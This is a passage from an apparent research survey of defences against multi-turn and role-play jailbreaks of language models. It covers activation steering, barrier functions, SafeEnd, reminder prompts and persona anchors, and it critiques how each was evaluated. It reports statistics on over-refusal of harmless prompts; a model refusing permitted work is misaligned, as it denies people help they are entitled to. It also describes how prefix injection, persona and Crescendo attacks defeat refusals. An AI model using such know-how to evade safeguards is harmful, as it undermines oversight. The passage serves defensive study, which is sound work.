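A gate reduces the side effects of the push by applying it only to some inputs. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) measured how much a gate helps. Their detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies an activation by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability of harm. The probe runs once, on the prompt. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the push stays on for the whole reply, and otherwise the model runs unchanged. They decided against a gate that checks every token, because the tokens after a flagged prompt also look harmful, so the gate would keep switching back on and steer every reply towards refusal.

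Their main test model was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward where a transformer looks back at earlier tokens. The attacks were prefix injection, which dictates how the reply should begin, role-play, and a fictional framing:

| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Prefix injection | Role-play | Fiction | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
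| Constant push | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Gated push | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The push provides all the protection here but also adds over-refusal, all of which the gate removes. Two transformers showed the same contrast. Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.0% of harmless prompts with the constant push and 10.0% with the gate, while Mistral 7B refused 69.0% with the constant push and 11.0% with the gate.

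The over-refusal figures make the gate look better than it is, because the detector had trained on harmless prompts of the same kind. On a harder set of harmless prompts, it raised a false alarm for 21%, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a much simpler rule, returning a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fires, worked just as well as the gate. They conclude that their gate adds no defensive strength of its own.

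This makes the defence depend on the detector, which can miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. A probe trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts learned to spot jailbreak templates, and on both transformers it flagged every harmless prompt that the researchers wrapped in one. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to its training data fixed this. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier gated method called CAST treated ordinary maths questions as harmful, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%.

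Length alone doesn't necessarily defeat a detector. Bosco and Srinivasan describe a version that weights each token by its own harm score, so that harmless filler can't dilute a harmful sentence, and they report that it still detected harm with 256 sentences appended. This should help when a long prompt contains a blunt request, but not with a Crescendo conversation if none of its messages scores as harmful.

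*ALTSTEER* uses a different signal. It asks whether the activation already points towards refusal:

s(x) = average over all layers of cos(hₗ(x), rₗ)

Here hₗ(x) is the activation of the input's final token at layer l, and rₗ is the refusal direction at that layer. The push switches on when s is above zero. Kwon and colleagues compute the direction differently from Arditi and colleagues. They subtract the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answers from the average on harmful prompts that it refuses. Since both sets of prompts are harmful, the difference should separate refusal from subject matter.

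This gate rarely fires on harmless inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B, 95.9% of the inputs that triggered it were harmful, and it left maths scores intact. But it caught only 76.5% of harmful inputs, and the ones it missed are likely to include many that matter most, because the gate doesn't fire when a request no longer points towards refusal, which is when the refusal signal needs restoring. Consistent with this, *ALTSTEER* barely changed how often Llama refused, with 92.3% on one benchmark against 93.5% without it. It did improve the form of the refusals, by adding a second push towards explaining the refusal and suggesting something safe.

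The second push has its own drawback. It grows as the reply gets longer, while the refusal push shrinks. With the settings for Llama, the refusal push starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128 and reaches zero at token 512. The share of replies with a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of those alternatives that contained harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a result, replies that offered an alternative containing harmful information went from about 2% of all replies to about 11%.

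### A push that vanishes on harmless inputs

A gate either applies a push or doesn't, so a request just below the threshold gets none. AlphaSteer (Sheng and colleagues, 2026) instead applies a push whose size depends on the input. Kwon and colleagues describe it as learning the push under a null-space constraint. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. If the push is a matrix multiplied by the activation, and the harmless activations lie in that matrix's null space, then harmless inputs get no push and the model treats them as before.

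If a model had only two numbers per activation, the first might always be twice the second for harmless inputs. The rule would then push each activation along the refusal direction by the first number minus twice the second. A harmless activation of (4, 2) would get a push of 4 − 4 = 0, and a blunt harmful request at (4, −1) would get a push of 4 + 2 = 6. The rule needs no threshold, and a half-suspicious input gets a moderate push. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves many directions that harmless inputs hardly use.

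This method has the same weakness as a gate. If an escalating conversation moves the harmful request to (5, 2), its push falls to 5 − 4 = 1, a sixth of what the blunt version received. The method is guaranteed to leave harmless-looking inputs untouched, including harmful ones that have come to look harmless. It handles partial drift better than a gate does, but it can't restore the model's recognition of harm once that is completely gone.

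### Keeping the activation inside a safe region

The methods described so far push activations in a fixed direction. Barrier methods instead learn the shape of a safe region and push activations towards it from wherever they are. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep a robot or vehicle within safe limits. A barrier function b is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it.

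Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply this to every token that a model writes. They run the model on safe and unsafe replies and collect the activation of each token. Every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even if the harmful part is one sentence. A small neural network then learns b from these examples. While the model writes, the method checks b at each token. If the token falls outside the region, it looks for the step *u* from the previous token's activation that stays closest to the step the model actually took, subject to a safety condition:

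minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇b(hₜ) · u + α · b(hₜ) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which safety rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. The new activation is hₜ₋₁ + u. The exact solution can be computed directly, without trial and error. On Qwen2 1.5B, each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method.

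Suppose safety is measured on a scale where anything above 5 is safe, so b is a token's position minus 5. If the previous token was at 6 and the current one has dropped to 4, b is −1. The rule then moves the current token to 6.01 when α is 0.01 and to 7 when α is 1. If the reply is already unsafe, with the previous token at 3 and the current one at 2, the small α moves the current token to 3.03, which is still unsafe, and the large one moves it to 6. A small α therefore stops a reply from getting worse but brings it back to safety only slowly.

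Tran and colleagues chose 0.01 for their main results, which average over nine known attacks. Attack success fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral 8B, from 19.5% to zero on Gemma 2 9B, from 23.9% to 0.7% on Qwen2 1.5B and from 6.1% to 1.3% on Llama 2 7B. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most four percentage points. The defence was much weaker when they used the same barrier only to trigger a fixed push, so tailoring the direction and size of each correction matters. This is the opposite of what the tie between gating and canned refusals would suggest. The results may differ because the barrier keeps checking while the model writes its reply.

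The near-zero rates are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because the training data came from the same nine attacks, though with different harmful requests. A tenth attack, which was not in the training data and adapts to the defence, succeeded 1.6% of the time on Llama 2 but 19.6% on Ministral, 24.8% on Qwen2 and 53.0% on Gemma, where the rate varied widely between runs. Raising α to 1 cut the attack's success rate on Qwen2 to 2.7%, but the model then refused 76.9% of harmless prompts and its general-knowledge score dropped from 55.7% to 37.8%. Even at the recommended setting, Qwen2's maths score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It fell almost as far at a tenth of that strength and under three other steering methods, so the cause may lie in the test set-up. Whatever the cause, the paper's statement that the method maintains maths performance doesn't hold for this model.

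Each of the ten attacks uses a single prompt. Tran and colleagues prove a safety guarantee that covers one step at a time and holds only if the learned region matches what people mean by safe. An escalation attack tests that condition, because if the tokens of a harmful reply sit among the harmless ones, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found, b may be positive throughout and the method would never intervene.

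The obvious remedy is to train on conversations, as Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) did in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. Their barrier function tracks the state of the whole dialogue. According to *TRACE* (2026), they trained it on conversations from four multi-turn attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, including Crescendo, and it blocks any turn that it predicts would move the conversation into the unsafe region. Despite the word "steering" in the title, the method is a filter. It works on an embedding of the dialogue, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, rather than on the model's activations. The method is therefore easier to add to a model whose internals are inaccessible, but it doesn't test whether restoring a refusal signal inside the model stops an escalation attack.

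### Role-play needs a second direction

Even where recognition survives, restoring refusal may not be enough. In the Falcon-Mamba results, the gated push nearly eliminated prefix injection, but role-play still succeeded 30.0% of the time. Bosco and Srinivasan read the replies and found that 169 of 200 opened with a refusal-like disclaimer with the push on, compared with 13 without it. Some of the replies that opened this way then supplied the harmful content anyway. The push had started a refusal, but the role-play instructions were still in the context and brought the rest of the reply back into character. A stronger push produced repetitive nonsense.

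They then looked for what the role-play was adding. They measured the difference that the role-play wrapper makes to the activation of a harmful request, and called it the persona direction. On Falcon-Mamba its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.30, so the persona pushes slightly against refusal but mostly does something else. The fix is to add the refusal direction and suppress the persona direction at the same time. The table shows it on Falcon-Mamba and, for a stronger attack that uses a ruthless persona, on Mistral:

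| | Falcon-Mamba, role-play | Mistral, ruthless persona |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Refusal push only | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Persona suppression only | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

The refusal push alone reaches 38.0% here rather than 30.0% because this comparison steers a single layer. Suppressing the persona alone does almost nothing, since it removes the character without pushing the model to refuse. Combining the two works far better than either alone.

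Whether the fix works also depends on where in the model the researchers measure the two directions. In Mistral's residual stream, the refusal and persona directions are closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 for ordinary role-play and 0.76 for the ruthless persona. The similarities are −0.11 and −0.02 when measured in the output of each layer's attention component, which gathers information from earlier tokens, before the layer adds that output to the stream.

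That alignment defeats the fix, because removing the persona direction from an activation also removes the part of the refusal push that lies along it. If c is the cosine similarity between the two directions, a fraction 1 − c² of the push survives along the refusal direction. That is 42% at a similarity of 0.76 and practically all of it at −0.02. Any refusal signal the model produced itself shrinks in the same way. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the combined fix in the residual stream, the ruthless persona succeeded 100.0% of the time.

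The refusal direction on its own also worked better when it was measured in the attention output instead of the residual stream. With pushes of equal size on Mistral, prefix injection succeeded 48.0% of the time with the residual-stream direction, and 15.0% or 23.0% with the attention-output direction, depending on where the push was applied. The two lower figures are statistically indistinguishable, so where the direction is measured matters more than where it is applied. The 48.0% figure is partly an artefact of scoring, because the automated judge counted garbled text as a successful attack.

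On transformers, the kind of model behind most chatbots, the evidence for the two-direction fix is limited. With ordinary role-play, pushing along the refusal direction alone raised the attack's success rate on Mistral from 63.5% to 78.0%. In a separate test, using both directions lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0%. The researchers attribute the remaining successes to a narrow working range, because slightly stronger suppression of the persona made Mistral's text incoherent. The drop to 5.0% against the ruthless persona comes from a single run. On Llama 3.1 8B, that attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time without any defence, so the model couldn't be used to test the fix.

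The fix failed on two other designs. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model that also carries a running state forward, the role-play wrapper hid the harmful requests from the detector, whose firing rate fell from 100.0% to zero. When the researchers forced the intervention on anyway, the refusal push lowered the attack's success rate from 19.0% to 8.0%, but adding persona suppression raised it to 57.0%. On Zamba2, which combines state-space and attention layers, the attack never worked without the fix but succeeded 8.3% of the time with it. Bosco and Srinivasan treat the fix as a patch that works against one kind of attack and must be calibrated separately for each model.

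Still, the result makes it harder to choose between defending the character and defending the refusal. On both models in the table, a persona jailbreak changed something that the refusal direction doesn't capture, which supports correcting the character. But undoing that change alone barely reduced harmful answers, whereas activation capping, which also corrects character without adding refusal, cut them by half or more. The persona direction is specific to one attack, while the Assistant Axis contrasts the default assistant with hundreds of roles, and moving towards the Assistant may also restore some of its trained caution. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and prompts.

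### Once per turn or once per token

An operator could restore the refusal signal once at the start of a conversation, at the start of each reply, or at every token. The choice could matter a great deal for attacks that build up over many turns.

*ALTSTEER* comes closest to acting at turn boundaries. It computes its gate score from the whole context just before the model starts to reply, so in a conversation it would compute a new score at each turn. Kwon and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful prompts, both alone and after one harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. The gate fired on 93.0% of the prompts alone and on 89.5% after the harmless exchange, a difference of seven prompts. Almost all of the drop came from one of the two benchmarks, where the rate fell from 94.0% to 88.0%.

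That result is reassuring about one turn of polite preamble, but it is weak evidence about escalation because the harmful request kept its original blunt wording, whereas Crescendo never states such a request. The test also recorded only whether the gate opened, so it doesn't give an attack success rate. The gate opened about as often as Llama refuses such prompts on its own, which is 93.0% on one benchmark and 96.0% on the other.

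None of these studies restores the refusal signal at each turn and measures whether an escalation attack then fails. O'Brien and colleagues tested only a constant push against such attacks. Hu, Robey and Liu act at each turn, but by blocking messages. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) also address attackers who spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking turns. Their defence uses both the user's messages and the model's responses.

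Steering only at the start of each reply would disturb the model less than steering every token. The role-play results suggest that the effect might not last, because many replies that opened with a disclaimer ended in compliance even though steering continued throughout. Stopping after the opening would leave the rest of the reply even more vulnerable. However, a completed refusal would stay in the conversation and might make the next refusal more likely.

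Knowing when to act is still the hardest part, and one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests suggests a possible solution. The harmful reply looked harmless after the full conversation but looked harmful again when a blunt statement of the attacker's goal replaced the conversation. A defence could therefore summarise in one sentence, at each turn, what the user is asking for and run its detector on the summary. This would work only if the model writing the summary could recognise the attacker's goal from the same harmless-looking history.

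## Countering the context with added text

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a model through a commercial interface don't have. They can change only the text the model receives, by deleting suspicious parts of the input, surrounding it with warnings, or adding text to counteract its influence. The last method has produced the most striking results so far, but they need careful checking.

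There is good reason to expect this to work, because the in-context learning that many-shot jailbreaks exploit also works for good examples. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, filled conversations of up to 50 turns with assistant replies that either all followed an instruction, such as answering in bullet points, or all broke it. In four open models, those earlier replies influenced the next answer more than the presence or position of the instruction did. The two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, kept following an instruction that nobody had given, because the earlier replies had followed it.

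In *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?*, researchers mixed the harmful exchanges of a many-shot prompt with ordinary ones, in which a user makes a harmless request and gets a helpful answer. The ordinary exchanges lowered the rate of harmful answers in some models and raised it in others, so a defender who wants to dilute an attack should probably use examples of refusal instead.

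### One refusal at the end

SafeEnd, the method in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, adds a single demonstration after the user's latest message. In this fixed exchange, someone asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant apologises, declines and recommends following security guidelines. SafeEnd uses the same exchange for every model and attack, and requires no training.

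The researchers tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took harmful requests from the standard collections HarmBench and AdvBench, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They ran many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo, PANDAS (a many-shot attack with added words of approval) and X-Teaming (an automated multi-turn attack).

They compared SafeEnd with five other defences. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt looks to the model and rejects strange ones. In-Context Defense inserts ten safety examples into the prompt. Goal Prioritization, as they ran it, generates five candidate replies and ranks them. MTSA and MUSE retrain the model on multi-turn data, which took 5.5 and 4.2 hours. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench:

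| Defence | Many-shot | Crescendo | Added time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 68.0% | 0.9 s |
| In-Context Defense | 55.0% | 66.0% | 0.3 s |
| Goal Prioritization | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7.5 s |
| MTSA (retraining) | 28.0% | 34.5% | – |
| MUSE (retraining) | 25.0% | 31.0% | – |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.05 s |

The perplexity filter predictably performed poorly, because many-shot dialogues are fluent text, which it rarely flags. SafeEnd did about as well on the commercial models. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o on every AdvBench request without a defence and on none with SafeEnd.

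The measured side effects were small. Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its score on LongBench v2, a test of long documents, fell from 27.0 to 26.8. Over-refusal on XSTest, the share of harmless prompts refused, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, whereas retraining with MUSE raised it to 28.0%. The largest relative increase in over-refusal was Qwen's on OKTest, another set of harmless questions, from 1.6% to 3.2%.

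SafeEnd, using a single short exchange, appears to work far better against Crescendo than the constant push toward refusal that O'Brien and colleagues tested on another model. At its stronger setting, that push also made the model refuse most harmless prompts. A result as strong as SafeEnd's needs a convincing explanation or independent confirmation, and it does not yet have either.

### Placement decides the result

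The researchers also tried putting the same exchange at the start of the context and in the middle of the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, these were the success rates:

| Attack and collection | No refusal added | Refusal at the start | Refusal in the middle | Refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
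| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

A single refusal example placed at the start of the context has almost no effect. In-Context Defense, which uses ten examples, did only slightly better (55.0% against 58.0%), so the number of examples seems to matter much less than how close the refusal is to the reply.

The theory behind SafeEnd does not predict this. The researchers interpret a many-shot attack as temporary fine-tuning, meaning that reading harmful examples changes the model's activations roughly as training on them would, until the context ends. In their experiments on Llama and Qwen, they placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation of the request's final token. After one example, this activation lay among those of harmful prompts. It shifted gradually as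 they added examples, and after 16 it lay entirely among those of harmless prompts. The shift resembles what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in Crescendo conversations, and it is useful evidence whether or not the theory is correct.

The theory describes the shift with a formula, which in simplified notation is:

shift ≈ −(η/N) · (J·g₁ + J·g₂ + … + J·g_N)

N is the number of harmful examples. Each g is the gradient for one example, which is the direction in weight space that raises the model's error on that example fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction. J converts a change in the weights into a change in the request's activation, and η is the size of the step. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the changes are small enough for their effects to add up. On this view, a refusal example adds a step in the opposite direction. The researchers argue that this step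 is large because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of activation space, while harmful examples push in more scattered directions.

The formula fits the researchers' own data poorly. It divides the sum by N, so 16 harmful examples that each contribute a shift of 1 produce the same total shift as one example. To reproduce the growing drift, η would have to increase with the number of examples, which would make the assumption of small changes harder to defend. Addition also ignores order, so the formula gives a refusal at the start the same weight as one at the end, although the measured success rates were 58.0% and 4.2% respectively.

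In Llama and Qwen, a token's activation can't depend on anything that comes after it. A refusal placed after the user's request therefore can't move the request's own activation back to the harmful region, although the theory says it does. The refusal can only affect later activations, including those at the point where the model begins its reply. The published drift measurements cover the attack without the defence, so they don't show what the refusal changes there.

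A simpler explanation is that the model continues in the manner of the most recent exchange before its reply, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A harmless exchange of the same length in the same place would have helped test this by separating the effect of the refusal from the effect of interrupting the attack, but the SafeEnd experiments have no such control.

### Which question does the model answer?

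Putting the example last is puzzling because it leaves the user's real request unanswered. The context then contains the attack and the request, followed by an unrelated question about security checks and a refusal of that question.

The paper's appendix gives the wording of the example but not the markers that separate speakers' turns, and the paper includes none of the resulting replies. Depending on the format, the model might return to the real request or keep talking about security guidelines. Llama Guard 3 would probably mark the second kind of reply as safe, even though it neither refuses the request nor answers it.

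The ability tests count against this worry, because a model that talked about security guidelines instead of solving the problem couldn't get 77.8% on school maths. If the researchers used the same format in those tests, as their description implies, the model does return to the user's question when it is harmless, and presumably also when it is harmful.

This makes it harder to explain why Crescendo and X-Teaming succeeded 0.0% of the time in all 16 tests, which covered four models, two collections and two attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking, the attack that inspired the method, still succeeded around 4% of the time on every model, whether its success rate had started at 63.5% or 10.2%. To stop every escalation attack and still answer about 91% of XSTest's harmless prompts, Llama would have to recognise the harm in each conversation. Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the harm in such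 conversations becomes largely invisible, at least in the activations of a closely related model.

The appended refusal may interrupt the attack early. Crescendo builds each message on the model's previous answer, so a single refusal or off-topic reply might be enough to stop it. The defence would then work, but it might also degrade long harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, which XSTest's single prompts don't test. A few complete conversations with the defence switched on would help to test this explanation.

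The examples in the attack may also have made the defence more effective. To keep the data uniform, the researchers began every malicious question in their demonstrations with "How can I" and formatted every harmful answer as a bulleted list. The question in the SafeEnd exchange begins with the same three words, so the refusal fits into the pattern it is supposed to break. Attackers have no reason to word their questions to match the defence.

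### Numbers that don't match

The main table labels its undefended rates as results for 32 examples, but they seem to be each model's highest undefended rate. When the researchers varied the number of examples from 32 to 256, they reported that undefended Qwen's rate rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%, and the table lists 39.5% for Qwen on HarmBench. The table's 63.5% for Llama matches that model's peak, at 64 examples.

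If so, the comparison somewhat overstates SafeEnd's benefit. At 32 examples, Qwen would have started from 22.0%, and SafeEnd would have removed about 18 percentage points instead of 36, which is still a large relative cut. There are also smaller errors. The reported average of 2.8% for defended Llama should be about 2.3%, based on the table's entries. The label of 32 examples also covers Crescendo and X-Teaming, which don't use lists of examples. These problems lower confidence in the exact figures but don't show that the defence fails.

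With SafeEnd, attack success rates stayed at or below 4.2% for Llama, 3.5% for Qwen, 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3 at every length from 32 to 256 examples. The researchers conclude that the defence doesn't weaken as demonstrations accumulate, but success rates can't establish that, because a model's resistance can change while attacks keep failing.

Suppose, as before, that an attack succeeds when the model's resistance falls to 1, that the exponent α is 0.5, and that a defence has raised resistance at 32 examples to 6. Increasing the number of examples eightfold, to 256, divides resistance by the square root of eight, or 2.83, leaving it at 2.1. The attack fails at both lengths, so the success rate looks flat, but resistance has fallen by almost two thirds and the attack would succeed at 1,152 examples. Measuring the probability of harmful answers, as Anil and colleagues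 did, would show whether SafeEnd flattens the curve or only raises it.

### Giving the system prompt more weight

Researchers worried about recency before anyone used it as a defence against many-shot attacks. Operators normally put their safety instructions in the system prompt, at the start of the context, so they are prone to instruction drift, in which the model follows them less as the conversation goes on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested for drift by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round, the researchers asked one copy a test question and used a short program to check whether it still followed its instruction. Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the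 other copy's, which it could only infer from that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues attribute this decline to the way the model divides its attention among earlier tokens. They followed a single attention component in a smaller Llama 2 model and measured the share of its attention that went to the system prompt. That share stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing and dropped sharply between turns, whereas it would have shrunk smoothly with every token if the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text. They suggest that the user's messages cause the drop by introducing material unlike anything already in the context. Their evidence shows that the two declines happen together, but not that one causes the other.

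Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention at every step:

new share = (old share)ᵏ

The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values intervene more strongly. The method then scales down the attention on everything else so that the total stays at 100%. With k = 0.5, the new share is the square root of the old one:

| Original share of attention | New share |
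|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 4% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% |

The boost grows as the system prompt's original share shrinks. When that share falls from 25% to 1%, a factor of 25, the new share falls only by a factor of five.

Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, so an operator who can only add text needs another method. Li and colleagues tested one as a baseline, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. They set the strength of each method so that all of them lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by about the same amount. Overall, split-softmax kept the model following the system prompt at least as well as repetition did. But it did best early in the conversation, while repetition did better in the later turns, where drift is worst. A third method, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference, worked very well in the first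 round and much less well afterwards. Repetition was therefore the simplest and most effective of the three for long conversations, although the repeated prompts use up context.

Robinette and colleagues later pushed the attention idea further. Their version computes attention to the instruction separately from attention to everything else, then mixes the two results in a fixed ratio of 60 to 40. However long the conversation grows, the instruction keeps its 60%. They compared this with several ways of adding or changing text after the model had broken an instruction, and measured compliance on Gemma 2 27B in conversations of 50 turns:

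| Remedy | Style instructions | Security and alignment instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 58.0% |
| Restate the instruction | 87.7% | 66.7% |
| Summarise the conversation, then restate | 91.5% | 68.7% |
| Rewrite the reply that broke the instruction | 20.8% | 56.7% |
| Separate attention for the instruction | 86.2% | 76.2% |

The style instructions concern format, such as the number of sentences in a reply. Most of the security and alignment instructions are prohibitions, such as never using a secret password or the word "bomb". Restating an instruction almost completely restored compliance with the style instructions but improved compliance with the security and alignment instructions by less than nine percentage points. The smaller gain is the better guide to what reminders might do for safety, since refusing harmful requests is also a prohibition. These instructions are still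 much easier than a real safety policy, because a program can check for a forbidden word.

Reminders can also backfire. The most elaborate one explained the mistake, showed a corrected reply and then restated the instruction. On Gemma 7B, it lowered compliance with the security and alignment instructions from 60.7% to 44.0% in ten-turn conversations. Robinette and colleagues think that repeating the forbidden words taught the model to use them. Separate attention, the best remedy on the other model, was the worst on Gemma 7B. It lowered average compliance from 56.7% to 41.0%, mainly because the model often dodged the question.

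### How much of a reminder is the interruption?

None of these tests separates the effect of a reminder's content from the effect of interrupting the conversation. Ding and colleagues separated the two for persona drift. Their remedy, the A-anchor, is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens that they insert once after a long programming session. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. It then demonstrates a terse reply format with a one-line computer command.

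To see whether the wording mattered, they built placebos with the same four-message structure but no mention of identity, on subjects such as unit conversion. They also tried repeating the anchor's instructions twice, before the session and just before the test question, without the demonstration. A judge model then scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers to questions about itself on the 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour:

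| Text added | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| A-anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, given twice | 2.99 |

The placebos recovered between a quarter and almost half of the anchor's gain, so any short, disciplined exchange seems to bring the model part of the way back. The identity wording contributes the rest, but the gain overstates the anchor's effect, because the anchor tells the model that it has no preferences and the test then asks for its favourite programming language. A high score shows that the model followed a recent instruction, but not necessarily that it returned to its earlier character.

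Claude Opus 4.1 illustrates the difference. It scored 0.93 after the programming session and 0.88 after meaningless filler, so it hadn't drifted. With the anchor it scored 2.77. Since the model hadn't shown this manner in either condition, the anchor must have imposed a new manner rather than restored an old one.

In a practical test, the anchor worked little better than a placebo. After long sessions, Ding and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for output in exact formats such as CSV, a plain-text table. It complied 82.1% of the time with nothing added, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo. The gains from the anchor and the placebo are statistically indistinguishable. Both shrank after about 100 further messages, although the anchor's effect on the personal questions lasted.

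Ding and colleagues also found that the reminder worked better in the conversation than in the system prompt. On four Claude models, moving the identity text to the system prompt lowered the scores by 0.15 to 0.43. This agrees with SafeEnd's placement results, on a different task and with newer models. Ding and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, so their experiments don't show whether an identity reminder would make a model refuse a harmful request. But their placebo result suggests that SafeEnd should be tested with the same control, because part of its effect may also come from the interruption.

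### When to remind and what to say

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares reminders that differ in timing and specificity, using 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every fourth turn, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the symptoms largely faded.

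The reminders were either a fixed two-sentence prompt to stay in character, the complete description of the character, or a new instruction that another model wrote for the occasion. Some conversations got them on a fixed schedule of three, and others only when the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline once reminders had begun:

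| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description | Schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder | On drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | On drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | On drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no reliable advantage over sending reminders on a schedule. It also used more of them, typically four or five of the fixed messages per conversation instead of three. One likely reason is that a trigger can respond only after drift has appeared, while a scheduled reminder sometimes arrives before it.

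The researchers showed the model each reminder for a single reply and then removed it, and the effect was brief. With the scheduled full description, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.19 over intervals without one. Part of that contrast comes from the steep drop at the start of every conversation, before any reminder. Still, a fixed reminder seems to work only while it remains in the context. In a follow-up, sending five scheduled reminders instead of three made the decline only slightly smaller.

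The tailored instructions did much better. At each trigger, a monitoring model read the character description, the last four messages and a table of the symptoms that the student was showing too much or too little. It then wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to change. The 87% is probably inflated, because the monitor's table listed the same questionnaire items that the judges used to score the outcome. The researchers tested the tailored instructions only with the drift trigger, so it isn't clear which part of the procedure produced the gain.

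These conversations had no attacker, and their purpose was to preserve an assigned role. Repeating a villain's description should work just as well for someone who wants the model to remain a villain. The difference between generic and tailored reminders still matters for safety. A tailored reminder would name the model's latest concession and tell it to go no further, which is more precise than a stock refusal about security checks.

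Such a reminder needs a monitor that can detect the concession. That was easy for Robinette and colleagues, because a program can check whether the model followed their instructions, and feasible with a symptom questionnaire. In an escalation attack, the monitor would have to detect a harmful aim in messages written to look harmless. SafeEnd avoids this problem by adding the same refusal every time, but the model must then determine which requests the refusal should apply to.

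## Training the resistance into weights or adapters

Steering and added text leave a model's weights unchanged, so the protection disappears whenever someone runs the model without them. The argument for training is that it should deepen the model's shallow safeguard, whereas these run-time methods only compensate for it. Most safety training uses single exchanges, so a model learns how to begin its reply to an obviously harmful question but learns much less about what to do late in a conversation in which it has already given too much away. Even a single reply can go wrong after a good start. In Bosco and Srinivasan's role-play tests, some replies began with a disclaimer and then moved to harmful content.

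A controlled comparison suggests that the training data are largely the cause. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that reads images as well as text, on either single exchanges or whole conversations, then tested it on conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model passed 12.6% of the original model's conversations as safe, 21.8% after training on single exchanges and 41.6% after training on conversations. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, raised the pass rate to 55.5% with conversations but lowered it to 17.1% with single exchanges. All these rates are low partly because the judge was strict about tone and could fail a conversation for a bare "no" or a lecture, even though neither is harmful.

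### Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raises the many-shot curve without changing its steepness. Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* when they combined fine-tuning with an input filter.

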